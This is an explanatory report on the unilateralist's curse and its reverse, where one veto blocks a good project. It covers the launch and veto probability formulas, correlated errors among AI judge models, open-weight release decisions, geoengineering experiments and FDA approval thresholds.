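# The unilateralist's curse in AI development: when one actor can launch a harmful project and when one veto can stop a good one

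## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse is an error that a group makes when any one of its members can act for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces it with an imagined group of scientists who are working on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the details could help other researchers prepare defenses, but it could also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

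Nobody in this story is selfish or malicious. The scientist who talked wanted what the others wanted but weighed the risks differently. The problem is that any one of them could reveal the secret, even if all the others wanted to keep it. If the group had been four times as large, it would have been more likely that at least one member favored publication, although the virus would have been exactly as dangerous.

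The lone scientist could have been right, and a single launch against the majority's wishes doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. The curse is a pattern across many such decisions, in which harmful projects go ahead more often than they should.

### Launching and vetoing

The *initiative* is the action under dispute, such as publishing a result, releasing an AI model or starting a training run. Its *true value*, written V*, is how much it would in fact add to or take from the common good. The people deciding don't know V*; each has only an estimate. "Common good" is deliberately broad. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, ties it partly to the wellbeing of everyone who matters morally, and also allows the distribution of that wellbeing and things that are valuable in themselves to count.

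In a *launch situation*, any one of several actors can carry out an initiative without the others' agreement. In a *veto situation*, any one of them can stop it, and Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling.

Suppose five people estimate the value of an initiative whose true value is −1 on some scale, and their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −1.0, −0.6 and +0.2. The average is almost exactly right, and four of the five have the sign right. But if any one of them can launch the initiative alone, the fifth will go ahead. The same arithmetic applies if any one of them can veto it. With every sign reversed, the initiative is worth +1 and four people would approve it, but the fifth estimates its value at −0.2 and stops it.

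A *wrongful launch* is the launch of an initiative with negative true value, and a *wrongful block* is the stopping of one with positive true value. Bostrom and colleagues use one name for both group errors. This report uses two, because a rule that reduces one error tends to increase the other. The *unilateralist's curse* is the excess of wrongful launches when each actor in a launch situation follows its own estimate. The *reverse curse* is the excess of wrongful blocks when each reviewer in a veto situation follows its own estimate.

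When any one actor can launch an initiative, a good one is seldom lost, since every actor would have to underrate it. A bad initiative seldom gets through when any one reviewer can veto it, since all of them would have to overrate it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, places unilateral action and required consensus at opposite ends of a spectrum. A movement that any two campaigners could start together falls between them. Requiring two people makes a harmful launch less likely, but a large field will still contain two who overrate the idea.

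### The winner's curse

The unilateralist's curse resembles an older idea in economics, the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces that idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who in 1971 discussed why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned the industry so little. A tract of seabed holds the same amount of oil whoever drills it, but some companies' experts estimate far too much and others far too little. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. Bids can differ widely. In a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

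*The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, gives the example of dealers bidding for a raw diamond that they plan to cut and resell. The dealer who wins learns, too late to change the bid, that every other dealer thought the stone was worth less. This suggests that the winner overestimated its value.

A launch situation works like such an auction because the highest estimate decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues note that a bidder wants something valuable for itself, while the actor in a launch situation is trying to do good for everyone. Another difference makes the launch case worse. A company that overpays for a dry tract bears the loss, and if it keeps overpaying it will run out of money. The harm from a mistaken launch falls on everybody, so nothing comparable removes the actor who misjudged or makes it more careful.

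In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each member of a group is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Averages of estimates improve in a similar way. But the *highest* estimate tends to lie further above the truth as more people make estimates. Adding competent, honest people to a group therefore improves its collective judgment, but also makes it more likely to do something harmful if any one member can act alone.

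### Rabbits and resolutions

Bostrom and colleagues use Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier in Australia, as an example of a launch that ended badly. Many people there could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 Austin did, reportedly remarking that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm." According to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* (2022), 24 rabbits landed in Melbourne on Christmas Day and went on to Austin's estate. Within three years there were thousands, and within fifty they had crossed the continent. Rabbits still cost Australian farming an estimated $200 million a year. Geneticists have confirmed that the invasion started with this one shipment.

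The example doesn't fit the theory neatly. Austin imported the rabbits for sport, according to an Australian National University history, rather than from a considered judgment about the common good. Many others evidently also thought rabbits in Australia were a good idea, since the Cambridge account counts at least 90 earlier importations, none of which became invasive. The theory also assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out, but here it probably mattered a great deal whose rabbits they were. The earlier arrivals were often tame, with floppy ears and fancy coats, while Austin's consignment included animals caught in the wild, which may have given their descendants an advantage in the Australian climate. It was still a launch situation, because no importer needed the others' consent and one release did the damage.

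The United Nations Security Council is a veto situation because any one of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a resolution that is not procedural. Bostrom and colleagues note that the Soviet Union used this power in the Council's early years to keep new members out of the United Nations. More recently, the United States has used it against resolutions criticizing Israel, and Russia and China have used it against resolutions on Syria.

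National interest explains some of these vetoes, and to that extent they aren't evidence of a reverse curse. But governments usually defend a veto in terms of the common good, and sometimes they may mean it. When the United States blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it said the text would get in the way of peace talks. Whether or not it was right, the Council's rules let one government's judgment override all the others. If the Council had ten permanent members, each judging for itself, a good resolution could fail because any one of the ten misjudged it.

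### When the curse applies

The curse arises only when several actors have the same option and their estimates of its value contain error. The actors must also share a goal, such as the common good, and each must act on its own estimate without considering what the others' restraint might imply. Irreversibility makes the curse worse but is not required. If an initiative is reversible, the group wastes effort undoing mistakes, and some actors may keep launching it while others keep undoing it.

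People often forget the condition that each actor acts on their own estimate. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that informal discussions treat the curse as a collective action problem for any group of altruists, when the central result depends on those altruists reasoning naively. This is fair as a point of theory, because actors who know they are in a launch situation can demand a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues base their remedy on this. Under their *principle of conformity*, actors in a launch or veto situation should act alone less often, by enough to remove the group's error.

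Real people mostly seem to reason naively. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were economic games with members of the public. Everyone who could trigger an event had the same goal but different information. Participants often went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. A dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, but in general participants still acted too often.

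A launch situation requires several actors who each have the option to act. If one careful person had the only button that could wipe out every mosquito on Earth, she should estimate the value of pressing it as best she can, and press if the estimate is positive. She may be wrong, but only in the way anyone may be, and she is not in a launch situation because nobody else has the option.

If a thousand careful people, including her, each have the same button, her press makes a difference only if the other 999 don't press theirs. This is her *decisive case*, the one in which her choice settles the outcome. In that case, 999 people who care about the same things have considered the question and decided not to press. Unless she knows something they don't, her judgment is probably the mistaken one. The mosquitoes and her evidence about them haven't changed, but she now has a strong reason to hold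 back that she lacked when only she had a button.

In practice, it can be hard to find out how many actors could launch a project on their own. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to start the process, so a chain reaction, and a bomb, might be possible. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments and could draw the same conclusion, but he didn't know who they all were and had no way to ask them.

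### Races and shared biases

Harmful initiatives also go ahead for reasons that have nothing to do with the curse, and the remedies differ.

In a race, an actor proceeds because it fears losing to a rival, even though it judges that everyone would be better off if nobody proceeded. Bostrom and colleagues note in their working paper that a decision driven by self-interest can go wrong simply because what is good for the actor differs from what is good for everyone. If every actor were told the initiative's true value, V*, those under the curse would see that it is negative and stop, while racers would carry on because they weren't mistaken about it. Sharing evidence therefore helps against the curse but does little about a race, which calls for changed incentives or an agreement that the parties can enforce.

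Rotblat's later conduct shows that the unilateralist's curse can be hard to distinguish from a race. At first he resolved to tell nobody what he had seen. When war broke out, he decided that disclosure would now be best for the world because the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set off the British bomb project. He was still in a launch situation, acting for the common good rather than for a prize, but his judgment of the common good now depended on what a rival was doing, which gave him one more thing to be wrong about. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. An AI developer who argues that a less careful company would otherwise get there first may be reasoning as Rotblat did or may be racing, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

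If all the actors overrate an initiative for the same reason, perhaps because they all trust the same overly favorable study, a single actor deciding for everyone would probably have launched it too. The working paper calls this kind of shared error "unrelated to the curse." Voting or averaging the estimates cancels independent errors but not shared ones.

Thaler describes an experiment that separates the two effects. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, well below the true value, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Although the students shared a bias toward caution, the winners lost about $2 a jar because each jar went to the boldest bidder. Likewise, a group of AI developers could lean toward caution and still include one that launches a harmful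 project. When a group is too pessimistic, letting any one member launch can even be useful, if only the optimistic outlier sees that a good initiative is good. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but suspect that it is rare.

In AI development, launch and veto situations are often nested. Suppose that four companies have each trained a model of similar ability and are deciding whether to release it as an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The companies are in a launch situation, because one release is enough and nobody can recall it. Inside each company, there may be a veto situation, because the security team, the lawyers and the safety reviewers may each have the power to hold the release back. A company's managers may complain, accurately, that any objection can stop a project, even while the industry as a whole releases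 too much. Adding a reviewer at the most cautious company would then do little to prevent releases by the other three. An analysis of any AI decision should therefore start with who could act alone and who could block the action alone, before estimating how good or dangerous the model is.

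## When any one actor can launch a project

If we know how many actors could launch an initiative alone, we can calculate the chance that at least one will. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each actor's estimate of the initiative's value is the true value, V*, plus a random error, and that the actors' errors are independent. An actor launches if its estimate is above zero, and one launch is enough for the initiative to go ahead.

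### The formula

Suppose the initiative is harmful, so V* is negative. An actor will launch it only if its error is large enough to hide the harm, which means the error must be greater than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. The probability that a given actor mistakes the harmful initiative for a good one is then

p = 1 − F(−V*)

The actor holds back with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and the probability that at least one of them launches is

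P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In their examples, Bostrom and colleagues assume errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. If V* is −1, an actor launches only if it overrates the initiative by more than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor launches is 49.9% with four actors, 57.8% with five, and 82.2% with ten. (Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50% at four actors, but the formula gives just under 50%.)

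As N grows, P approaches certainty. Bostrom and colleagues prove in a footnote to their working paper that the only exception is when errors have an upper limit smaller than the harm, so that nobody can make a big enough mistake. But more harmful initiatives need many more actors before a launch becomes likely. If V* is −2, it takes 31 actors to push the chance of a launch above 50%, and if V* is −3, it takes more than 500. A very harmful initiative may therefore be fairly safe when only five governments can afford it, but very unsafe once thousands of people can. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes this point about cooling the planet by spraying sulfates into the stratosphere. Most cities could afford to do it, and if each city could decide for itself, one would almost certainly start, even if most of the world thought it was a terrible idea.

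Analysts can also easily undercount N, the number of actors able to launch a project. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether this was a mistake. An analyst who had counted only the governments would have put N at four and missed the magazine.

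### When the project is good

When V* is instead +1, the initiative fails to launch only if every actor underrates it by more than 1. A single actor does so 15.9% of the time, but five independent actors all do so in only about 1 in 10,000 cases.

| Actors who could launch alone | Harmful project (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good project (V* = +1) never launches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
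| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82.2% | about 1 in 100 million |

So the sign of V* decides whether extra actors do harm or good. Nobody knows the sign in advance, but it may be possible to estimate how often initiatives of a certain kind turn out well. Suppose every initiative is worth either +1 or −1. Five actors will launch about 16 more of every 100 good initiatives than a single actor would, and about 42 more of every 100 bad ones. The four extra actors are an improvement only if more than about 73% of the initiatives are good. In a field where most new ideas are beneficial and mistakes are no larger than successes, like much of ordinary software, it makes sense to let anyone launch. The break-even point rises if a bad initiative does more harm than a good one does good.

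All these figures describe actors who simply follow their own estimates. Actors who allow for the curse would launch less often.

### Larger errors

For a given number of actors, the chance of a launch depends on the size of the harm relative to the size of the errors. If V* stays at −1 but the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 2, one actor launches 30.9% of the time and a group of five 84.2% of the time. With these larger errors, the five would still miss a good initiative only about 0.3% of the time. If the standard deviation halves to 0.5, the five launch the harmful initiative 10.9% of the time, less often than a single actor with the original errors. Better evidence, if it is available, can therefore reduce harmful launches more than cutting the number of actors from five to one.

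With a standard deviation of 1, the five actors do the most expected damage when V* is close to −1. An initiative worth −0.1 goes ahead 95% of the time but does little harm. One worth −3 would do a lot of harm but goes ahead less than 1% of the time. That last figure assumes people judge disasters as accurately as minor nuisances, and Armstrong gives a reason to doubt that they do. Extreme disasters are rare, so there is little data about them and people have to rely on models. Different people's models give very different answers, which makes the curse worse. If the standard deviation is 3 for an initiative worth −3, the chance that at least one of the five actors launches is 57.8%, the same as in the original example, and the harm is three times as great.

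A general leaning toward caution offers some protection, but a launch can still be likely when there are many actors. Suppose every actor tends to rate initiatives 1 too low, so that an initiative worth −1 looks on average like −2. If their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one actor launches it is 10.9% with five actors and 68% with fifty.

### Shared errors

The model's least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. AI companies hire each other's staff, train on much of the same text and test their models on the same public benchmarks. If a benchmark fails to detect a dangerous ability, every company that relies on it will miss that ability too.

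In the extreme case, all five actors make exactly the same error, so either all of them want to launch or none does. The chance that a harmful initiative with V* = −1 goes ahead then falls from 57.8% to 15.9%, the same as for one actor, for an effective N of 1. But a majority vote is much less likely to catch a shared mistake. The five approve the harmful initiative only about 3% of the time when their errors are independent, compared with 15.9% of the time, always unanimously, when they all make the same error.

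Real cases fall somewhere between. Statisticians often describe them with an effective number of independent estimates,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the actual number of estimates and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. With five actors and a correlation of 0.5, n is about 1.7, so the average of their estimates is only as reliable as the average of 1.7 independent ones.

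Using this n in the launch formula would understate the danger, because the formula for n concerns averages, while a launch depends on the highest estimate. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five launches an initiative worth −1 is about 41%, roughly the same as for three independent actors. Using an n of 1.7 would have given 25%. Partly shared errors weaken a vote more than they weaken the curse, so a group of similar companies can have much of a large group's risk of a harmful launch but little of the accuracy that a large group gains by voting.

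Some of the best measurements of shared error come from AI models that developers use to judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 2.6. A simulation of independent voters with the same error rates predicted that a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right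 71.8% of the time.

Kohli's figures are also relevant to the launch case. An individual model was wrong on about 32% of the items, and at least one of the nine was wrong on 71%. If their errors had been independent, at least one would have been wrong on about 97%. At least one model was therefore wrong about as often as would be expected with three independent judges, again more than the 2.2 that applies to voting. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but with independent errors there would have been almost no such items.

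Newer or more varied judges might do better, but variety alone may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were worth only 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Shared errors remained across different model families, prompt styles and training seeds (the random starting points of training). Bostrom and colleagues, citing work by the political scientist Krishna Ladha, note that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but Kohli's panel evidently had far more than that.

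These models were classifying sentences and comparing answers, not judging whether a release would be dangerous, so the exact numbers don't carry over to AI companies. But it is still useful to ask where each company's estimate came from, because five companies that independently tested for a danger and found none provide much better evidence than five that all read the same reassuring report.

### When one launch isn't enough

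The formula also assumes that the first launch settles the matter. Armstrong accepts the theory but argues that society often has protections that the model leaves out. Suppose a researcher screening molecules by computer finds one that looks promising against malaria but may have side effects. Many others are screening molecules too, so this seems to be a launch situation. Yet the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages meant to find such dangers before a drug reaches the market and can hurt patients.

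Armstrong makes a similar point about entrepreneurs. Most people may be right that a given startup will fail, but a market economy benefits when founders try anyway. In the terms used here, V* for the attempt can be positive even if the product is probably worthless, because the occasional success is worth more than the many failures cost.

This is a good objection to applying the formula everywhere, and it narrows the cases to worry about. Armstrong lists small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies, and he considers future AI to be all three. When leaded gasoline appeared in the 1920s, governments were poorly equipped to catch pollution, so its designer's own judgment was the main safeguard. For an AI project, the question is whether anything after the launch could still stop the harm. A company that offers a model through its own servers can monitor how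 people use it and withdraw it, but publishing the weights removes those safeguards.

### Experiments

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) ran a laboratory experiment on solar geoengineering, the sulfate spraying that Armstrong discusses. *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* tested whether the country that prefers the most cooling would set the temperature for everyone. The experiment put 144 students at the University of Bologna in teams of two, with each team representing a country, though the instructions never mentioned climate. In the main part, teams played in groups of six for 15 rounds. Each round, a team received 150 units of play money and could produce up to 15 units of "cooling" at a cost of 4 each. The group's total cooling affected every team. In each group, two teams had an ideal total of 2, two of 6 and two of 10, and a team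 lost 10 units of money for every unit the total was above or below its ideal.

A team with an ideal of 10 saves 10 and pays only 4 for each unit it adds, so it has a reason to continue until the total reaches 10. The best total for the group is 6, at which the six teams together earn 716, compared with 620 at a total of 10. The actual total averaged 9.8, and the teams that wanted the most cooling produced 86% of it. The group earned 82% of what it could have.

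In half of the sessions, teams could also undo each other's cooling. The average total in these sessions was 5.97, almost exactly the best level, but totals varied widely. They were zero or less in about 23% of cases and 15 or more in about 16%. Earnings dropped to 34% of the best possible, much lower than in the sessions where cooling could not be undone, partly because teams spent money canceling each other's work.

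Abatayo and colleagues found strong support for one part of the theory, that the most eager actor determines the outcome when acting is cheap. But their experiment tests the structure of a launch situation and not the curse itself, because the teams differed in what they wanted, not in what they believed. Everyone knew all the payoffs, so a team that pushed the total to 10 was not mistaken about its own interests.

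The experiments by Lewis and colleagues, in which people usually acted too often, did test the curse directly. One of their games is simple enough to calculate. According to Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the game, a reward is equally likely to be in Box A or Box B. The group must open B if any member chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Each player receives a private signal that points to one of the boxes, along with the chance that the signal is correct, from 51% to 100%. Because the signals are independent by design, the game can show how people behave in a launch situation but not how much real experts' errors overlap.

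On average, a signal is right 75.5% of the time. Suppose the reward is in A, and players choose B whenever their signal points there, however weakly. A lone player would wrongly open B 24.5% of the time, but at least one player in a group of five would do so about 75% of the time. The best strategy is to ignore weak signals for B and to require a stronger signal as the group gets larger.

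## When any one reviewer can veto a project

The launch formula also applies to vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues note in their original paper that the two situations are equivalent, "with merely the sign reversed," and illustrate this with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world, alive or dead, sheds a tear for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. A treaty that every signatory must ratify can likewise fail because one refuses, however much the others want it.

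### The formula with the sign reversed

Suppose five reviewers must all approve a project with a true value of +1. As before, their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Each reviewer vetoes the project only if they underrate it by more than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that all five approve it is therefore 42.2%, and the chance that at least one vetoes it is 57.8%. A harmful project worth −1 gets through only if all five overrate it by more than 1, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

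Each added reviewer makes a veto more likely. One reviewer alone would approve 84% of projects like this, but a panel of ten would block the project 82.2% of the time. Vetoes can also easily accumulate without anyone noticing. A research project may need the consent of a funder, an ethics board, a lawyer and a head of department, although nobody decided to set up a panel of four.

Very good projects are less likely to be blocked. Five reviewers block a project worth +2 10.9% of the time, and one worth +3 less than 1% of the time. The risk is higher if people judge extreme cases less accurately, as it is for very harmful projects when any one actor can launch.

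Compared with a single reviewer, a panel of five reviewers who can each veto a project stops about 16 more of every 100 harmful projects and about 42 more of every 100 good ones. If half of all projects are good, the panel is better only if a harmful project does at least 2.6 times as much damage as a good one does good. Some risks reach that ratio, but many don't.

### Reviewing before publication

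People sometimes cite the unilateralist's curse as a reason to review articles or online posts before publication, because a lone author may misjudge the danger. The same argument also applies to the reviewers. An author who publishes something that everyone else considers harmful overrides the group, and so does a reviewer who blocks a post that the rest of the review board thinks is fine. If five reviewers each have a veto, they will suppress a post worth +1 more often than not.

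The usual suggestion is to have pre-readers vote instead of giving each one a veto. A majority vote among five would block the good post only about 3% of the time, and would let through a post worth −1 equally often. Some forums already let readers vote posts up or down, but only after publication. That may be soon enough for a misleading argument, but not for a post that reveals someone's home address. Voters also need to understand the danger, and explaining it to many people may spread the information that the reviewers wanted to contain.

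A group can also let members vote no without vetoing. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, analyze a rule under which each member can vote yes, vote no or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. Under plain unanimity, a member with mild doubts must either approve the proposal or block it. Under this rule, that member can vote no and leave the outcome to the majority. In the model, members who share the group's goal veto only when the evidence available to the group is strongly skewed, while members whom the proposal would hurt in any case always veto. The group pools its information at least as well as under majority rule, and no member does worse than under unanimity.

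### One veto or several

A single regulator with a veto does not produce the reverse curse, because there are no other reviewers whose mistakes could also block a project. If its estimates are right on average, it blocks 15.9% of projects worth +1 and allows the same share of projects worth −1. An agency with thousands of staff counts as one reviewer if it combines their advice into one judgment, but as several if each department can veto a project on its own.

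A single regulator can still block too much if it leans toward caution. If it underrates every project by 1.2, it will block a project worth +1 about 58% of the time, as often as the panel of five unbiased reviewers who each hold a veto. An applicant who saw only the refusals couldn't tell whether bias or the veto rule was to blame, but the remedies differ. If the five unbiased reviewers switch to a majority vote, they will block the good project only about 3% of the time. Five reviewers who each underrate projects by 1.2 would block it about 65% of the time by majority vote, more often than any one of them would alone. Condorcet's theorem works in reverse here, because each voter is wrong more often than right. Correcting a shared bias requires changing what the reviewers know or the consequences they fear.

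Complaints about too many vetoes often treat these problems as one. *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy* describes the journalist's argument that American institutions have become "vetocracies," the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's term for systems in which too many people can stop things from being built. Some of the people who block projects may be misjudging the common good, which is the reverse curse. But a homeowner who blocks new apartments to protect a view may be judging their own interests accurately, and better evidence about the city's housing needs won't change their mind.

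### What regulators have to fear

Statisticians call approving something bad a Type I error and rejecting something good a Type II error. Here they correspond to a wrongful launch and a wrongful block. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* gives examples from several kinds of agency. A space agency may launch a rocket that will fail, or ground one that would have flown. A family service may break up a reasonably healthy family, or leave a child in an abusive home.

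These errors aren't always equally visible. Everyone can see a rocket explode, but if a reviewer grounds a rocket that would have worked, nobody finds out. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes this argument about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by FEE, a free-market foundation. When the FDA approves a harmful drug, journalists can identify some of the victims and blame the agency. When it refuses a good one, the people who die as a result lie in "an invisible graveyard." Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to delay.

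The same difference in visibility can mislead outsiders. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* objects that a critic of the FDA's faster approvals in the 1990s counted only the harm from approved drugs. If faster approval causes hundreds of deaths but saves thousands of lives, patients as a whole are better off.

Regulators also face pressure to approve. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, notes that before 1962 the FDA's procedures left it poorly equipped to resist drug companies that wanted approval. So we can't infer from the incentives alone whether a regulator is too cautious, or by how much.

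### The 1962 drug law

In 1962 the US Congress strengthened the FDA's veto. Until then, the agency had at most 180 days to object that a company hadn't shown a new drug to be safe. If it didn't object in time, the company could sell the drug. The new law removed the deadline and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people.

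Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted how many drugs introduced each year contained a chemical nobody had sold before. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948–62, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the law.

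A comparison with Britain supports a large effect, though somewhat smaller than the model's estimate. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This is a relative fall of 54%, compared with the 66% the model implies for the later period. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the effect because British companies also sold to Americans, so the US law would have discouraged some British drugs too.

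Peltzman's evidence suggests that the 1962 law kept useful drugs off the market, not just useless ones. He reasoned that if companies had been selling many useless drugs before the law, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them. But new drugs' prices and market shares changed little between their first and fourth years on the market. He estimated that one year's new drugs before the law gave consumers $43.0 million of benefit beyond their price in the first year, while consumers wasted only $0.4 million on ineffective drugs. Overall, by his estimate, the law cost consumers a net $330 million to $400 million a year, about the same as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. He warned readers to treat these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

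As a check, Peltzman looked at hospitals, whose drug committees should have been harder to fool. New drugs from just before the law initially took 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories, compared with 14.0% elsewhere. Four years later the hospital share had risen to 11.8%, close to the 13.6% elsewhere, so the early gap may not have reflected expert skepticism. Peltzman suggested that the hospitals had been slow or too cautious, perhaps because one bad choice would affect many patients.

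Seidman is less confident about the economics, which rest on what he calls a "long chain of assumptions." He argues that doctors choose drugs but don't pay for them, learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, and rely heavily on information from manufacturers. If he is right, sales could have stayed steady either because the drugs worked or because doctors never found out that they didn't. The hospital figures have the same weakness. The evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs is therefore much stronger than the evidence about what the missing drugs were worth.

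Peltzman's article also left out safety, the concern that led to the law after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe. His longer study tried to weigh such disasters against delays to important drugs, but Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative because nobody knows how many disasters the law prevents.

### A different threshold for each disease

How cautious a drug regulator should be depends on what happens to patients who go without the drug. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that if thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the right level of caution for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

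By convention, an ineffective drug should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in a working paper with the same title, explain how to find a better threshold. Let α be the chance of approving an ineffective drug and β the chance of rejecting an effective one. If a drug is equally likely to be effective or ineffective, and N patients have the disease, the expected harm after the trial is

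½N(c₁α + c₂β)

c₁ is the harm per patient from the side effects of a useless drug, and c₂ is the harm per patient from lacking a useful one. Both range from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Montazerhodjat and Lo set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug, based on national data about the adverse effects of medical treatment. For c₂ they used the severity of the disease under existing treatments, calculated from deaths and disability. They then added the harm done during the trial, when some volunteers may take a useless drug and everyone else may be waiting for a useful one, and chose the threshold and trial size that minimized the total harm.

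| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Leukemia | 0.21 | 6.4% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. In the working paper, the usual 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for five: diabetes, prostate cancer, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. On these figures, the FDA is too cautious about most of these deadly diseases, but not cautious enough about the five that make up about three-quarters of all the cases in the table.

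The conventional approach also accepts a fairly high risk of rejecting good drugs. Companies often design trials to have an 80% chance of detecting that an effective drug works. The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, and if each has an 80% chance, both will succeed only 64% of the time. A single agency that requires a drug to pass several tests can therefore make rejecting a good drug more likely, just as giving several reviewers a veto would. Montazerhodjat and Lo's best trials would detect an effective drug about 98% of the time for nearly every disease, but would need roughly 1,000 to 2,450 patients in each group.

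The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that half of all candidate drugs work. If 60% of candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the best threshold would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, and a smaller share would lower it. That share may also depend on the threshold. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and a useless drug has a 1% chance of passing. A company that knows its drug is useless will run the trial only if approval would bring in more than $5 billion. A looser threshold would make such gambles more attractive, so regulators would see more useless drugs.

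*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) analyzes the FDA's rules in this way and concludes that the agency should loosen its threshold in one of the cases it considers. The model leaves out lawsuits and insurers who won't pay for doubtful drugs. Both discourage companies from selling useless drugs, so there may be fewer false approvals than the model allows for.

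*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the wider economy, which also suggests that delay can do great harm. In early 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a drug works. It had published similar guidance for medical devices in 2010 but had held back on drugs, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The new guidance could help the agency make better use of what it knows, but it doesn't by itself make the threshold depend on the disease. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes that the first approach the draft proposes is still to calibrate trials to the Type I error rate.

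### When a veto doesn't stop the project

These calculations assume that a project doesn't happen if a reviewer refuses it. Mulligan finds that before the FDA approves a treatment, patients make heavy use of substitutes that are outside the agency's jurisdiction and may be unsafe or ineffective. The harm from a refusal then includes the harm from whatever people use instead.

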